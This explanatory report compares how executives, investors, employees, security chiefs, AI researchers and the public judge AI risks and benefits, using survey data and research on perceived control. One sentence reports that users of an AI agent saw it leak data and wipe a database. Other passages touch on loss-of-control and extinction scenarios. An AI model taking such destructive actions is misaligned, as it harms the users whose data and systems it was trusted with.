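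Executives still describe modest changes when asked about their own companies. Just Capital's chief executive, Whittaker (2026), reports in *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era* that 52 per cent of leaders in the fall 2026 wave had redefined or moved existing roles in the past year, and 15 per cent had made layoffs. A survey of 750 American finance chiefs found that 44 per cent planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The researchers calculated that such cuts would total about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4 per cent of all jobs in the economy (Fortune, 2026). In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, covered in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9 per cent of chief executives planned to shrink their workforce because of AI that year, and 55 per cent expected to hire more people.

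These answers don't necessarily contradict the leaders' pessimism about unemployment. A company that stops hiring graduates has not laid anyone off, but if many companies do the same, more graduates will be out of work. The finance chiefs were describing plans for one year, while the public may be thinking of a longer period.

### Safety threats, spending and oversight

The groups also differed in which safety threats worried them. In the first wave, Just Capital asked respondents to rank five threats. Disinformation was among the top two for 65 per cent of leaders and 66 per cent of investors, and malicious use was for 49 per cent of leaders and 64 per cent of investors. Only 21 per cent of leaders and 12 per cent of investors put loss of control in their top two. The public's answers were more evenly spread, with four of the five threats each in the top two for about 43 per cent.

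Loss of control ranked much lower in January, and Just Capital suggested that people might have become more realistic about near-term risks. A simpler explanation is that the list of threats had grown from five items to seven, so the average share of respondents placing each item in their top two fell from 40 per cent to about 29 per cent. One new item, "erosion of human oversight", was also similar enough to loss of control that it could have taken some of its votes. In April, concern about loss of control rose again, but all three groups still put misinformation and malicious use first.

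Corporate leaders were as concerned about safety as the public but wanted to spend less on it. In January, 59 per cent of the public thought companies should spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety, while 66 per cent of leaders thought up to 5 per cent was appropriate. For helping workers displaced by AI, 59 per cent of the public wanted more than 5 per cent, and 57 per cent of leaders preferred up to 5 per cent.

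The sums in dispute are small relative to company revenue. The consultancy BCG found that companies planned to spend about 1.7 per cent of their revenue on AI in 2026, and 5 per cent of that is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue. Leaders presumably know roughly what their companies spend on AI, but most members of the public don't and may choose a higher percentage simply to show that they think safety matters.

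Corporate leaders seem to want more regulation of AI than the public does. In January, 78 per cent of leaders and 79 per cent of investors said AI should face more oversight than social media had, compared with 59 per cent of the public. Just Capital calls this counterintuitive and suggests that businesses may want clear rules and a level playing field. That is plausible, but the question included no details of what the oversight would consist of.

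In the first wave of the survey, the public supported a wider range of specific policies than leaders did, even ones that might slow innovation or raise costs. Leaders and investors favoured rules against misinformation and rules to protect or label content. They were less keen on taxing AI or its profits, or on extended financial support for displaced workers.

Leaders were similarly selective in their answers to two January questions. Similar shares of leaders (74 per cent) and the public (77 per cent) agreed that companies should pay the full electricity costs of new AI infrastructure. But only 53 per cent of leaders thought companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, compared with 78 per cent of the public. Most companies don't build data centres, so most executives can support the electricity rule at little cost to their own firm, but many of them might hope for a tax break.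 Executives' agreement that AI needs more oversight is therefore a poor guide to which safety measures they would accept.

### What chief executives mean by AI risk

Some surveys of chief executives appear to show much more alarm. In February 2026 the Conference Board, a business research organisation, and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, surveyed 142 chief executives about risks to their industry. Sixty per cent named AI or new technology, more than named any other risk, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now*. It was the first time this risk had topped the list since the Conference Board began asking about AI in 2024.

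AI's lead was only one percentage point, however, which is one or two of the 142 chief executives surveyed. Inc. Arabia's *60 Percent Of CEOs Fear AI More Than War* misrepresents the result, because the chief executives could name several risks and 59 per cent named geopolitical instability.

The fears behind the figure were largely commercial. Inc. Arabia describes the concern that a company may fall behind its rivals if it invests too little in AI, or waste money if it invests too much. Another fear was disruption of the whole industry. Axios describes how a viral report or an announcement from an unexpected company can now send share prices down. Even so, the chief executives' confidence in the economy rose in the same survey, and CIO Dive reported that the share planning to increase capital spending went from 22 to 35 per cent.

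Chief executives were gloomier by October, when the same two organisations surveyed 131 at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Peck (2026) reports in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* that concern about AI had risen significantly in three months, and that 94 per cent listed cybersecurity among their top AI-related concerns. Most still kept to their spending plans.

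For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, and asked them to choose their top three AI risks. Data privacy and cybersecurity came first (53 per cent), followed by lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41 per cent), regulatory or compliance problems (39 per cent) and technological failure (38 per cent). Only 13 per cent chose AI's environmental impact.

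In a survey about corporate investment, "lack of control" more likely means that a company can't explain or predict what its own systems do than that humanity could lose control of its future, as some AI researchers fear. For example, a bank might be unable to explain why its software refused a loan, which is a serious problem but not an existential one.

For many chief executives, the risk is also personal. Half of those in BCG's survey believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right. In a second BCG survey, *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 351 chief executives thought on average that 35 per cent of their performance evaluation depended on meeting goals for returns on AI, while 274 board members put the share at 27 per cent. About 60 per cent of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing the change to AI. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so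 it has an interest in making the stakes look high, but it has no obvious interest in reporting that boards are moving too fast.

These are mostly risks to the firm, meaning losses of money, customers, reputation or position. Risks to society are harms to people outside the firm, such as unemployment, political manipulation or human extinction. The two can overlap, since a data breach hurts both a company and its customers, but they often call for opposite responses. An executive who fears falling behind and a worker who fears losing a job to AI could both truthfully tell a pollster that AI is a serious risk, even though the executive will want to adopt AI faster and the worker will usually want companies to slow down.

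Company documents also give more attention to risks that could hurt the company itself. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reviewed what 1,002 large American companies had made public about nine AI issues. It found nothing on any of these issues from 498 of the companies. Twenty-three per cent had an AI policy that mentioned protecting personal data, but only 10 per cent had one that addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Companies may do more than they disclose, and privacy law gives them a good reason to put data protection in writing.

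Investors worry about AI as a financial risk. Those in BCG's 2026 survey believed in AI's economic potential but worried about inflated market expectations and wanted proof that the spending would pay off. That worry seems to have grown. According to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026), 87 per cent of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey that fall saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in spring. Someone could hold this view without expecting AI itself ever to become dangerous, since disappointing technology can also cause a crash.

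### The Yale poll of 2023

One well-known poll, by Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, did ask chief executives about human extinction. In June 2023, CNN reported that 42 per cent of the 119 chief executives polled at the institute's summit, or about fifty people, said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Thirty-four per cent said ten years and 8 per cent said five. The other 58 per cent said that it could never happen and that they were not worried.

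The word "could" makes the result hard to interpret. A chief executive could have agreed whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. The answers as CNN reported them also left no obvious place for people who thought AI might destroy humanity, but not for another fifty years. The timing may also have affected the answers. ChatGPT was about six months old, and two weeks earlier the heads of several frontier AI companies had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

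The nearest equivalent in the later surveys is Just Capital's question about loss of control, which 21 per cent of leaders ranked among their top two safety threats in the fall of 2025. That does not mean executives had become calmer, because a ranking shows only which threats people put above others. An executive might rank disinformation first because it is already happening and still think AI could one day destroy humanity. The Yale poll did not ask chief executives whether extinction worried them more than a competitor did.

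### Why leaders are more hopeful

The affect heuristic, the tendency to judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling, is a plausible explanation, but it does not account for all of leaders' judgments about AI. Leaders have reason to feel good about AI, since 91 per cent said in January that it had improved their own productivity, compared with 52 per cent of employed Americans. If that feeling shaped all their judgments, they should also have seen less danger than the public did. But they were about as concerned about safety, and more of them expected AI to worsen unemployment and damage the environment.

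However, group averages cannot rule out the heuristic. There is some sign of it within the public, where people who were excited about AI were among the most likely to expect it mainly to create jobs. The investors' answers also changed as the heuristic predicts. Between January and April, the share expecting a net positive effect fell from 94 to 76 per cent, while the share highly concerned about social stability rose from 38 to 55 per cent and the share highly concerned about safety rose from 50 to 62 per cent.

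But Just Capital attributes the investors' change partly to events in those months. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, and users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, reported leaked data and a wiped database. News like this would lead people to rate AI's benefits lower and its risks higher even without the heuristic. A better test would be whether the individual leaders who expect the largest benefits are also the least concerned about safety.

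Familiarity does not explain the gap well either. In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 adults whether they would support pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 72 per cent said yes. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Just Capital poll, support was 78 per cent among people who used AI every day and 59 per cent among those who rarely or never used it. Mentioning careful evaluation invites agreement, but all respondents were asked the same question. If using AI were enough to make people relaxed about it, daily users should have been the least likely to support a pause or slowdown.

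A simpler explanation is that the groups have different harms in mind, and that those harms fall on different people. The questions about jobs support this best. In January, leaders were 15 points more likely than the public to expect AI to worsen unemployment, but 8 points less likely to be highly concerned about social stability, which the survey described in terms of falling demand for labour, lower wages and inequality. In the fall, the differences were 17 and 7 points. Either difference in concern could be due to chance, but leaders were less concerned both times. They seem to expect the harm but give it less weight, perhaps because they don't expect to lose their own jobs to AI.

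The public also expects the gains to be uneven. In April, 72 per cent said AI benefits shareholders, but only 32 per cent said it benefits workers. Someone who thinks AI benefits shareholders but not workers could reasonably accept every forecast about profits and productivity and still doubt that AI will be good for society. More information about what AI can do might not change that person's mind.

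Some of the gap may also come from differences in income, education and sex, which Just Capital's comparisons do not adjust for.

Investors profit from AI as executives do but do not have to fund safety measures from a budget they manage, so comparing the two groups partly tests whether the hope of profit explains executives' views on spending. In April, 56 per cent of investors wanted companies to spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment on safety, close to the public's 59 per cent, while most leaders still preferred 5 per cent or less. For displaced workers, 43 per cent of investors and 58 per cent of the public wanted more than 5 per cent, but only 17 per cent of leaders did, though that share had roughly doubled since the fall. Hoping to profit from AI evidently does not stop people from wanting more spending to address its harms, so leaders' reluctance might come from having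 to manage the budget.

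## Executives, employees and security chiefs inside the same companies

An executive and an employee may use the same chatbot at work, but only the executive can cancel the contract. If perceived control matters, the executive should see less danger in the chatbot. Two surveys come close to testing this. Charter, a workplace research and media company, questioned executives, managers and other employees. The insurer AXIS questioned chief executives and chief information security officers ("security chiefs"), who protect a company's data and computer systems.

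### Trust in AI by rank

In August 2026 Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work, at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, divides them into 503 executives (from vice-presidents to owners and founders), 1,547 managers and 2,952 other employees. Among executives, 32.8 per cent said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 34.8 per cent of managers and 16.3 per cent of other employees. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that the question was about work decisions. Executives were also more than twice as likely as employees to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

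The two-point difference between managers and executives could easily be due to chance. But if authority made people trust AI, executives should have trusted it more, since they have much more authority than most managers. The two groups may instead have similar uses for it. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, told Batchelder that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders need, while employees deal with specifics, where its gaps are easier to see. If so, leaders and employees could both be right about how well AI handles their own work.

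Trusting AI over one's own judgment is also odd evidence that executives feel in control, although they might still feel able to catch the AI's mistakes. In the survey, 81 per cent of executives said they always or usually checked its output, compared with 71 per cent of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted, which Elliott attributes to having less fear that a mistake would cost them their job. People who use an answer they doubt have noticed the risk and accepted it. Peck also points out that Charter asked people how much they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice on important decisions.

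A question about society comes closer to measuring perceived risk. *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI Over Their Own Judgment* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of employees were pessimistic about AI's impact on society, compared with 17 per cent of executives. When Charter asked about AI's impact on their own organisation, 85 per cent of executives and 56 per cent of employees were at least somewhat optimistic. Most executives can decide how their company uses AI, which could explain their optimism about the company. But they have little influence over what AI does to society, so control probably doesn't explain why they were also less pessimistic than employees on that question.

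Everyone in the survey used AI, so the gap isn't between users and non-users. Worry about losing jobs may explain some of it. In separate interviews with 91 workers, the researchers found that the better people became with AI, the more they realised how much it could do without them. Elliott thinks executives are mostly free of this worry.

### Chief executives and security chiefs

AXIS's *AI Impact on Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey, conducted by an independent company, of 261 chief executives and 239 security chiefs at British and American companies with at least 250 employees. In the survey, 19.5 per cent of chief executives and 29.7 per cent of security chiefs were not confident that AI would strengthen their organisation's cyber defences over the next three years. Someone could doubt that AI will improve a company's defences without thinking that AI is dangerous,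 so the question is only an indirect measure of perceived risk.

AXIS's cyber division produced *CEO and CISO Views on Risk, Reward, and Readiness* with the company's marketing and communications division. AXIS sells cyber insurance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that company leaders disagree about cyber risk and may be less prepared than they think. The report concludes that chief executives champion AI while security chiefs tend to see it as a new source of risk. AXIS's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the detailed results support a weaker conclusion.

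The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with four statements.

| | US chief executives | US security chiefs | UK chief executives | UK security chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI tools to help make cybersecurity decisions | 82.6 | 83.0 | 49.6 | 37.0 |
| More ready than peers for risks from their own use of AI | 65.9 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 44.9 |
| Prepared to contain a significant cyberattack | 94.9 | 92.9 | 70.7 | 81.9 |
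| AI-driven attacks are the greatest emerging cyber threat | 31.2 | 27.7 | 22.0 | 19.7 |

Views differed more by country than by role. Among American chief executives, 8.0 per cent were not confident that AI would strengthen their defences, compared with 32.5 per cent of British ones. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between chief executives and security chiefs. In the United States the two roles trusted AI tools equally, and in Britain the 12.6-point gap between them was barely statistically significant.

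Americans also made up a larger share of the chief executives than of the security chiefs, which exaggerates the difference between the roles. AI tools were trusted by 67.1 per cent of chief executives and 58.6 per cent of security chiefs, a gap of 8.5 points that would have been about 6 if both groups had the same mix of countries. Age may matter too. In AXIS's *AI Driving New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), 23.1 per cent of executives aged 55 or over believed AI would improve their company's defences, compared with 77.4 per cent of those aged 35 to 44.

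British security chiefs felt more prepared to contain an attack than British chief executives did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the person who handles the failures always worries most. The difference might still be consistent with perceived control, since the security chief would run the response. Security chiefs would then be confident about their own work and less confident about AI tools, whose behaviour they can't fully control.

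Asked for the greatest risk AI posed to their organisation's cybersecurity, security chiefs most often chose "shadow AI" (27.2 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent of chief executives). The term refers to employees using AI tools without approval or safeguards, which is hard to control. Chief executives most often chose data leakage (28.7 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent of security chiefs). Charter's survey gives security chiefs some reason to worry about hidden use, since 36 per cent of AI users had concealed their use from a manager, colleague or client. However, they usually did so because they feared seeming incompetent, and the tools they hid may have been approved.

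Chief executives were also not clearly less worried than security chiefs about attackers using AI. In both countries, slightly more chief executives than security chiefs named AI-driven attacks as the greatest emerging threat, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among their cyber concerns, behind fraud, while security chiefs ranked ransomware first.

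AXIS's figures also cannot show how far an executive disagrees with the security chief at the same company. AXIS surveyed 138 American chief executives but only 112 American security chiefs, so at least 26 of the chief executives had no security chief from their own company in the survey.

### Research on control and optimism

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best-known of Langer's six studies, in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Twenty-seven chose their own ticket, and the experimenter chose for the other 26. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen their own wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted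 $1.96.

In another study, some people learned their ticket's three numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who had learned the numbers gradually kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Langer concluded that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity, which matter in games of skill, can make people overconfident in games of chance.

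Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts four failed attempts that Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it seemed to, some participants had chosen one of the identical options because they already believed it was better. Klusowski and colleagues also suggest that Langer's office workers may have asked for more money because they liked the player on their ticket, or because they would have regretted selling a winner.

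Executives therefore don't necessarily think AI is safe simply because they chose to adopt it. A company's use of AI also differs from a lottery because executives can reduce many of the risks. Clark and Wohl make a similar point about poker and stock trading, where people overestimate their skill but skill does affect the result. If executives are wrong, they are more likely to be overestimating the control they do have.

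Neil Weinstein's 1980 research on unrealistic optimism is closer to an executive's situation because it concerns events in ordinary life. Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. The events included owning a home and having a heart attack before the age of 40 (Kruger and Burrus, 2004, *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*). On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The size of the bias depended partly on how controllable an event seemed.

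Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and confirmed that people who perceive more control over an event tend to be more optimistic about their own chances. But Kruger and Burrus found that this optimism reverses for common misfortunes, which people think are more likely to happen to them than to others. Executives might therefore underestimate their company's chance of a rare AI disaster without underestimating its chance of everyday errors.

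Similarly, 84 per cent of AXIS's American respondents thought their organisation would contain a major cyberattack faster than its industry peers. That looks like unrealistic optimism, but Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, warn that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. For example, if a few very badly defended companies drag down the average, most of the others really are better than average.

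*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed studies of how managers think and act when facing risk, and compared the results with decision theory, in which people weigh each possible outcome by its probability. It concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. Managers pay more attention to how much they could lose, and their decisions depend heavily on whether they are focused on meeting a performance target. They also distinguish sharply between gambling, where they have to accept the odds, and taking risks, where they expect to improve the odds through skill. Shapira later surveyed 700 managers, and in *Risk Taking* (1995) again found that they did not base decisions on a consistent assessment of likely outcomes.

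### How control could make AI seem safer

These findings suggest how an executive might come to see AI as fairly safe. The executive thinks of what could go wrong, such as an AI system leaking customer records, and then of what the company could do about it, such as trying the system on a small scale, buying insurance, changing supplier or stopping the project. Because each problem has a response, an estimated 5 per cent chance of failure seems like a starting point that good management can improve on. Harms that no company can manage alone get less attention because they are nobody's job. That would fit the low rank that Just Capital's corporate leaders gave to loss of control, which some staff at frontier AI companies fear.

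A security chief deals with the incidents that these precautions fail to prevent, and has to check for unapproved tools. An employee usually has to work with whatever system the company chose, and may lose their job if it works well enough to replace them. Neither can easily stop the project, so the same system could seem riskier to them than to an executive, even if all three agreed on how often it fails.

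However, if managers care more about the size of a loss than its probability, as March and Shapira's findings also suggest, a small chance of human extinction should alarm them. To explain why it doesn't, one has to assume they think mostly of losses that affect their own targets. That is plausible for chief executives like those in BCG's survey, who expected to be judged partly on returns from AI.

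### Whether control explains the differences

Charter and AXIS recorded people's jobs, not how much control they felt they had, and jobs also differ in pay, workload, access to information and the consequences of mistakes. KPMG came closer to measuring perceived control in a 2026 survey, which found that 73 per cent of leaders were confident they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57 per cent a quarter earlier. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, links the rise to growing use of cost reviews, usage budgets and monitoring dashboards. But to test perceived control as an explanation, one would also need to know whether the confident leaders saw less risk than the others.

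Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. About three-quarters trusted generative AI, but only 66 per cent trusted AI agents, which can act with less supervision. This difference gives some indirect support to the perceived-control explanation, though people may also trust agents less because they are newer or make more mistakes.

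Senior managers may also know how little control their company has over AI. Fortune (2026) reports a poll by the consultancy Pearl Meyer of 116 board members, chief executives, other top executives and the senior managers below them. The senior managers, who probably do most of the work of introducing AI, were the least convinced that anyone was clearly responsible for the decisions and results. The evidence is weak because so few people were divided among four groups, but it suggests that people at the top of a company can overestimate how much control it has.

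Perceived control might explain why executives in Charter's survey were more optimistic about their own organisations, but it probably doesn't explain why they were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, reviewed earlier studies and found that perceived control mainly changes people's estimates of their own risk, not of other people's. An executive who feels in control should therefore expect their own company to be fine, but could still think AI will harm many others. Trust in a chatbot doesn't explain the lower pessimism about society any better, since someone can rely on it for market research and still fear mass unemployment.

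Researchers could directly test whether perceived control explains why executives, security chiefs and employees judge AI risk differently. They would recruit one of each from many companies and ask them about an AI system that all three use. Each person would estimate the chance that the system will cause a particular harm in the coming year, and say how far they personally could prevent the harm or stop it once it began. They would then estimate the same risk for a similar company and for society as a whole. If perceived control explains the differences, the gaps should mostly disappear among people who report equal control, and should be largest when people judge their own company.

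Even this could mislead, because people who already feel that AI is safe may say they can control it for that reason. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which they describe the same AI system to a group of executives, telling a random half that the company can leave the contract at a month's notice and the other half that it must stay for five years. Everyone would then estimate how likely the system is to make a serious error in its first week. The contract doesn't affect that likelihood, so if the executives who could leave gave lower estimates, feeling in control would have made the system seem less dangerous to them.

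## Academic AI experts and the public rating the same AI scenarios

Two groups that disagree about AI may be thinking of different things, such as a chatbot that drafts reports and a machine that takes people's jobs. To reduce this problem, researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked AI academics and ordinary Germans to rate the same short scenarios. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found that the academics saw less risk than the public did, and that the two groups differed even more over the benefits. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

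### The scenarios and the people who rated them

The researchers wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales without a neutral midpoint. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true, which the researchers call its value. They also rated the risk to society, but the researchers dropped those ratings from the analysis because they followed the ratings of personal risk so closely.

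Brauner and colleagues used a simplified version of the psychometric method. They didn't ask about dread, familiarity or control, so their data show how large the gap between experts and the public is but can't be used to directly test what causes it.

For the public sample, a panel company recruited 1,354 people who roughly matched the German population. The researchers removed those who rushed or failed an attention check, leaving 1,100 (the preprint's abstract gives 1,110). For the expert sample, they wrote to about 450 AI researchers and ended up with 119, 77 of them from Germany. The median expert had five years' experience and five publications. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and the others said they were well informed or had basic knowledge. Many were evidently junior academics, who have little say in what the large AI companies build.

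The experts were also more often men (78 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of the public) and younger (a median age of 36.5, compared with 51). The comparison does not adjust for sex or age, and men have tended to rate risks lower in other surveys, so some of the gap may not be due to expertise.

### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, on which one step of the original scale equals 40 points.

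| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but none is much larger than half a step. Expert status accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation between people in average risk ratings. A randomly chosen expert would see *more* risk than a randomly chosen member of the public roughly a third of the time. The title of Petrova's news article about the study, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026), is therefore an exaggeration. The groups mostly agreed about which scenarios were likely (a correlation of 0.73) and which would be good or bad (0.86). Experts were not enthusiastic either, since their average value rating was slightly below zero.

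The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. In this table, the experts' rating comes first in each pair.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −78 / −40 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | −4 / −22 |
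| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| writes scientific articles independently | 19 / 44 | 42 / 34 | −14 / −10 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

Experts and the public were closest in how likely they thought AI was to divide society. Both thought it unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, but experts thought it much less likely than the public did. The public also gave higher odds to loneliness and to humans losing control of AI. Experts gave higher odds to AI improving people's health, favouring certain groups of people and becoming humorous. Brauner and colleagues name medical diagnosis and criminal use as areas where the groups' evaluations were similar, and legal and political decisions as areas of tension.

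The public rated self-driving cars 47 points riskier than experts did, one of the widest gaps in perceived risk. But experts rated 17 of the 71 scenarios as riskier than the public did, including AI that knows everything about a person, AI that controls which messages people receive, and AI that writes scientific articles. The last may seem more threatening to academics because writing such articles is part of their job.

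Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so the expert average for any one scenario comes from about 25 people and has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The gap over cars is too large to be due to chance, but the gap over scientific articles might be. Experts' averages also varied more from scenario to scenario than the public's, which Brauner and colleagues interpret as more nuanced judgment. Some of that variation is probably noise, because averages of 25 people fluctuate more than averages of about 230.

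In the preprint's table, experts rated AI destroying humanity more negatively than the public did (−81 versus −43), although the text says the opposite. Yet experts gave the scenario a lower risk rating. People were told to assume that the scenario had come true when they rated its value, but not when they rated its risk, so the experts' answers are consistent if they thought extinction would be terrible but very unlikely. The experts in *Rating the Risks* seem to have judged hazards in much the same way.

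The public's answers are more puzzling because, on average, people rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less bad than an AI that knows everything about them. Some may have found extinction too far-fetched to take seriously, or answered without much thought. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief scenarios capture people's feelings more than their considered opinions.

### How much risk counts in the verdict

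Brauner and colleagues also examined how risk and benefit combine in people's overall verdict on AI. They averaged each person's ratings and used regression, which estimates how much value changes when perceived risk rises by one point and perceived benefit stays the same, and vice versa. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results are:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

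Experts therefore weighted risk about a third as heavily as benefit, while the public weighted it about half as heavily. The difference between the two risk weights is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose two people agree that an AI system has the highest possible risk (100) and a fairly high benefit (50). One weighs risk and benefit like the average expert and the other like the average member of the public.

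| | Expert weights | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Effect of risk | −19.5 | −36.1 |
| Effect of benefit | +31.2 | +35.2 |
| Overall value | +1.6 | −4.5 |

The first person narrowly approves of the system and the second narrowly disapproves, although they agree on every fact about it that the study measured. More information about its risks and benefits might not settle their disagreement.

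But such cases should be rare. At a risk of 50, the first person would approve once the benefit passed 32 and the second once it passed 31, so they would nearly always agree. The public gives more weight to risk, but the experts' equation starts from a lower point, and at moderate risk these differences roughly cancel out.

Experts were more positive on average because they saw less risk and more benefit in the scenarios, not because they weighted risk and benefit differently. If experts had given the same average ratings for risk and benefit as the public, their equation would put their value at −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual −19.7. Roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups comes from their ratings of benefit. Just Capital's surveys of executives showed something similar, with a wide gap over whether AI would do good on balance and a narrow one over safety.

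Experts and the public saw almost the same risk in AI destroying many jobs, but experts rated the scenario slightly positive overall and the public rated it clearly negative. The main difference was again in perceived benefit, which experts rated at 13 and the public at −14. Perhaps experts were thinking of higher productivity or less drudgery, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

The results by scenario also give reason to doubt that experts disregard risk. When Brauner and colleagues repeated the regression across the 71 scenarios instead of across people, the weights on risk were nearly equal, at −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public. Both groups rated riskier-seeming scenarios lower by about the same amount. The lower weight among experts appears only when individual experts are compared, and those who generally saw more risk were only a little more negative about AI. Treating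 either set of weights as a description of how an individual judges a particular scenario would be a version of the ecological fallacy, so the worked example above is only an illustration.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that perceived risk and benefit explained 96 per cent of the differences in average value between scenarios in the public sample. The perceived likelihood of a scenario made no significant difference to how good or bad people thought it would be.

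The same people rated both risk and benefit, so the data also bear on the affect heuristic. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended strongly to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30). This difference is consistent with the public relying more on an overall feeling about AI and experts judging its risks and benefits more separately. Brauner and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people adjust the two judgments to avoid feeling ambivalent.

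The researchers also suggest that experts' familiarity with AI may make risk matter less in their judgments. But the study did not measure familiarity, and a general effect of familiarity would not easily explain why experts saw more risk in some scenarios.

### Dread and familiarity among Italian workers

A smaller study did measure dread and familiarity. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, 156 of them in IT, to rate the overall riskiness of seven digital threats from 1 to 7. Participants then answered questions about each threat's dread and unknown risk, based on the nine classic scales.

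| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar threat, yet participants rated it the second least risky. Those who dreaded it more also rated it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those less familiar with it did not (−0.05). This counts against the idea that people fear AI because it is new. The link with dread tells us less because the questions about dread and risk overlap. The researchers defined generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, so participants were probably not thinking of systems that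 escape human control.

Carbone and colleagues sorted IT staff and other workers into four clusters by how much dread and unknown risk they saw across seven threats. The two clusters that found the threats most familiar contained 54 per cent of IT staff and 35 per cent of other workers. The two clusters with the most dread contained 41 per cent of IT staff and 34 per cent of other workers, a difference that could be due to chance. IT staff seemed more familiar with the threats but did not seem to dread them any less.

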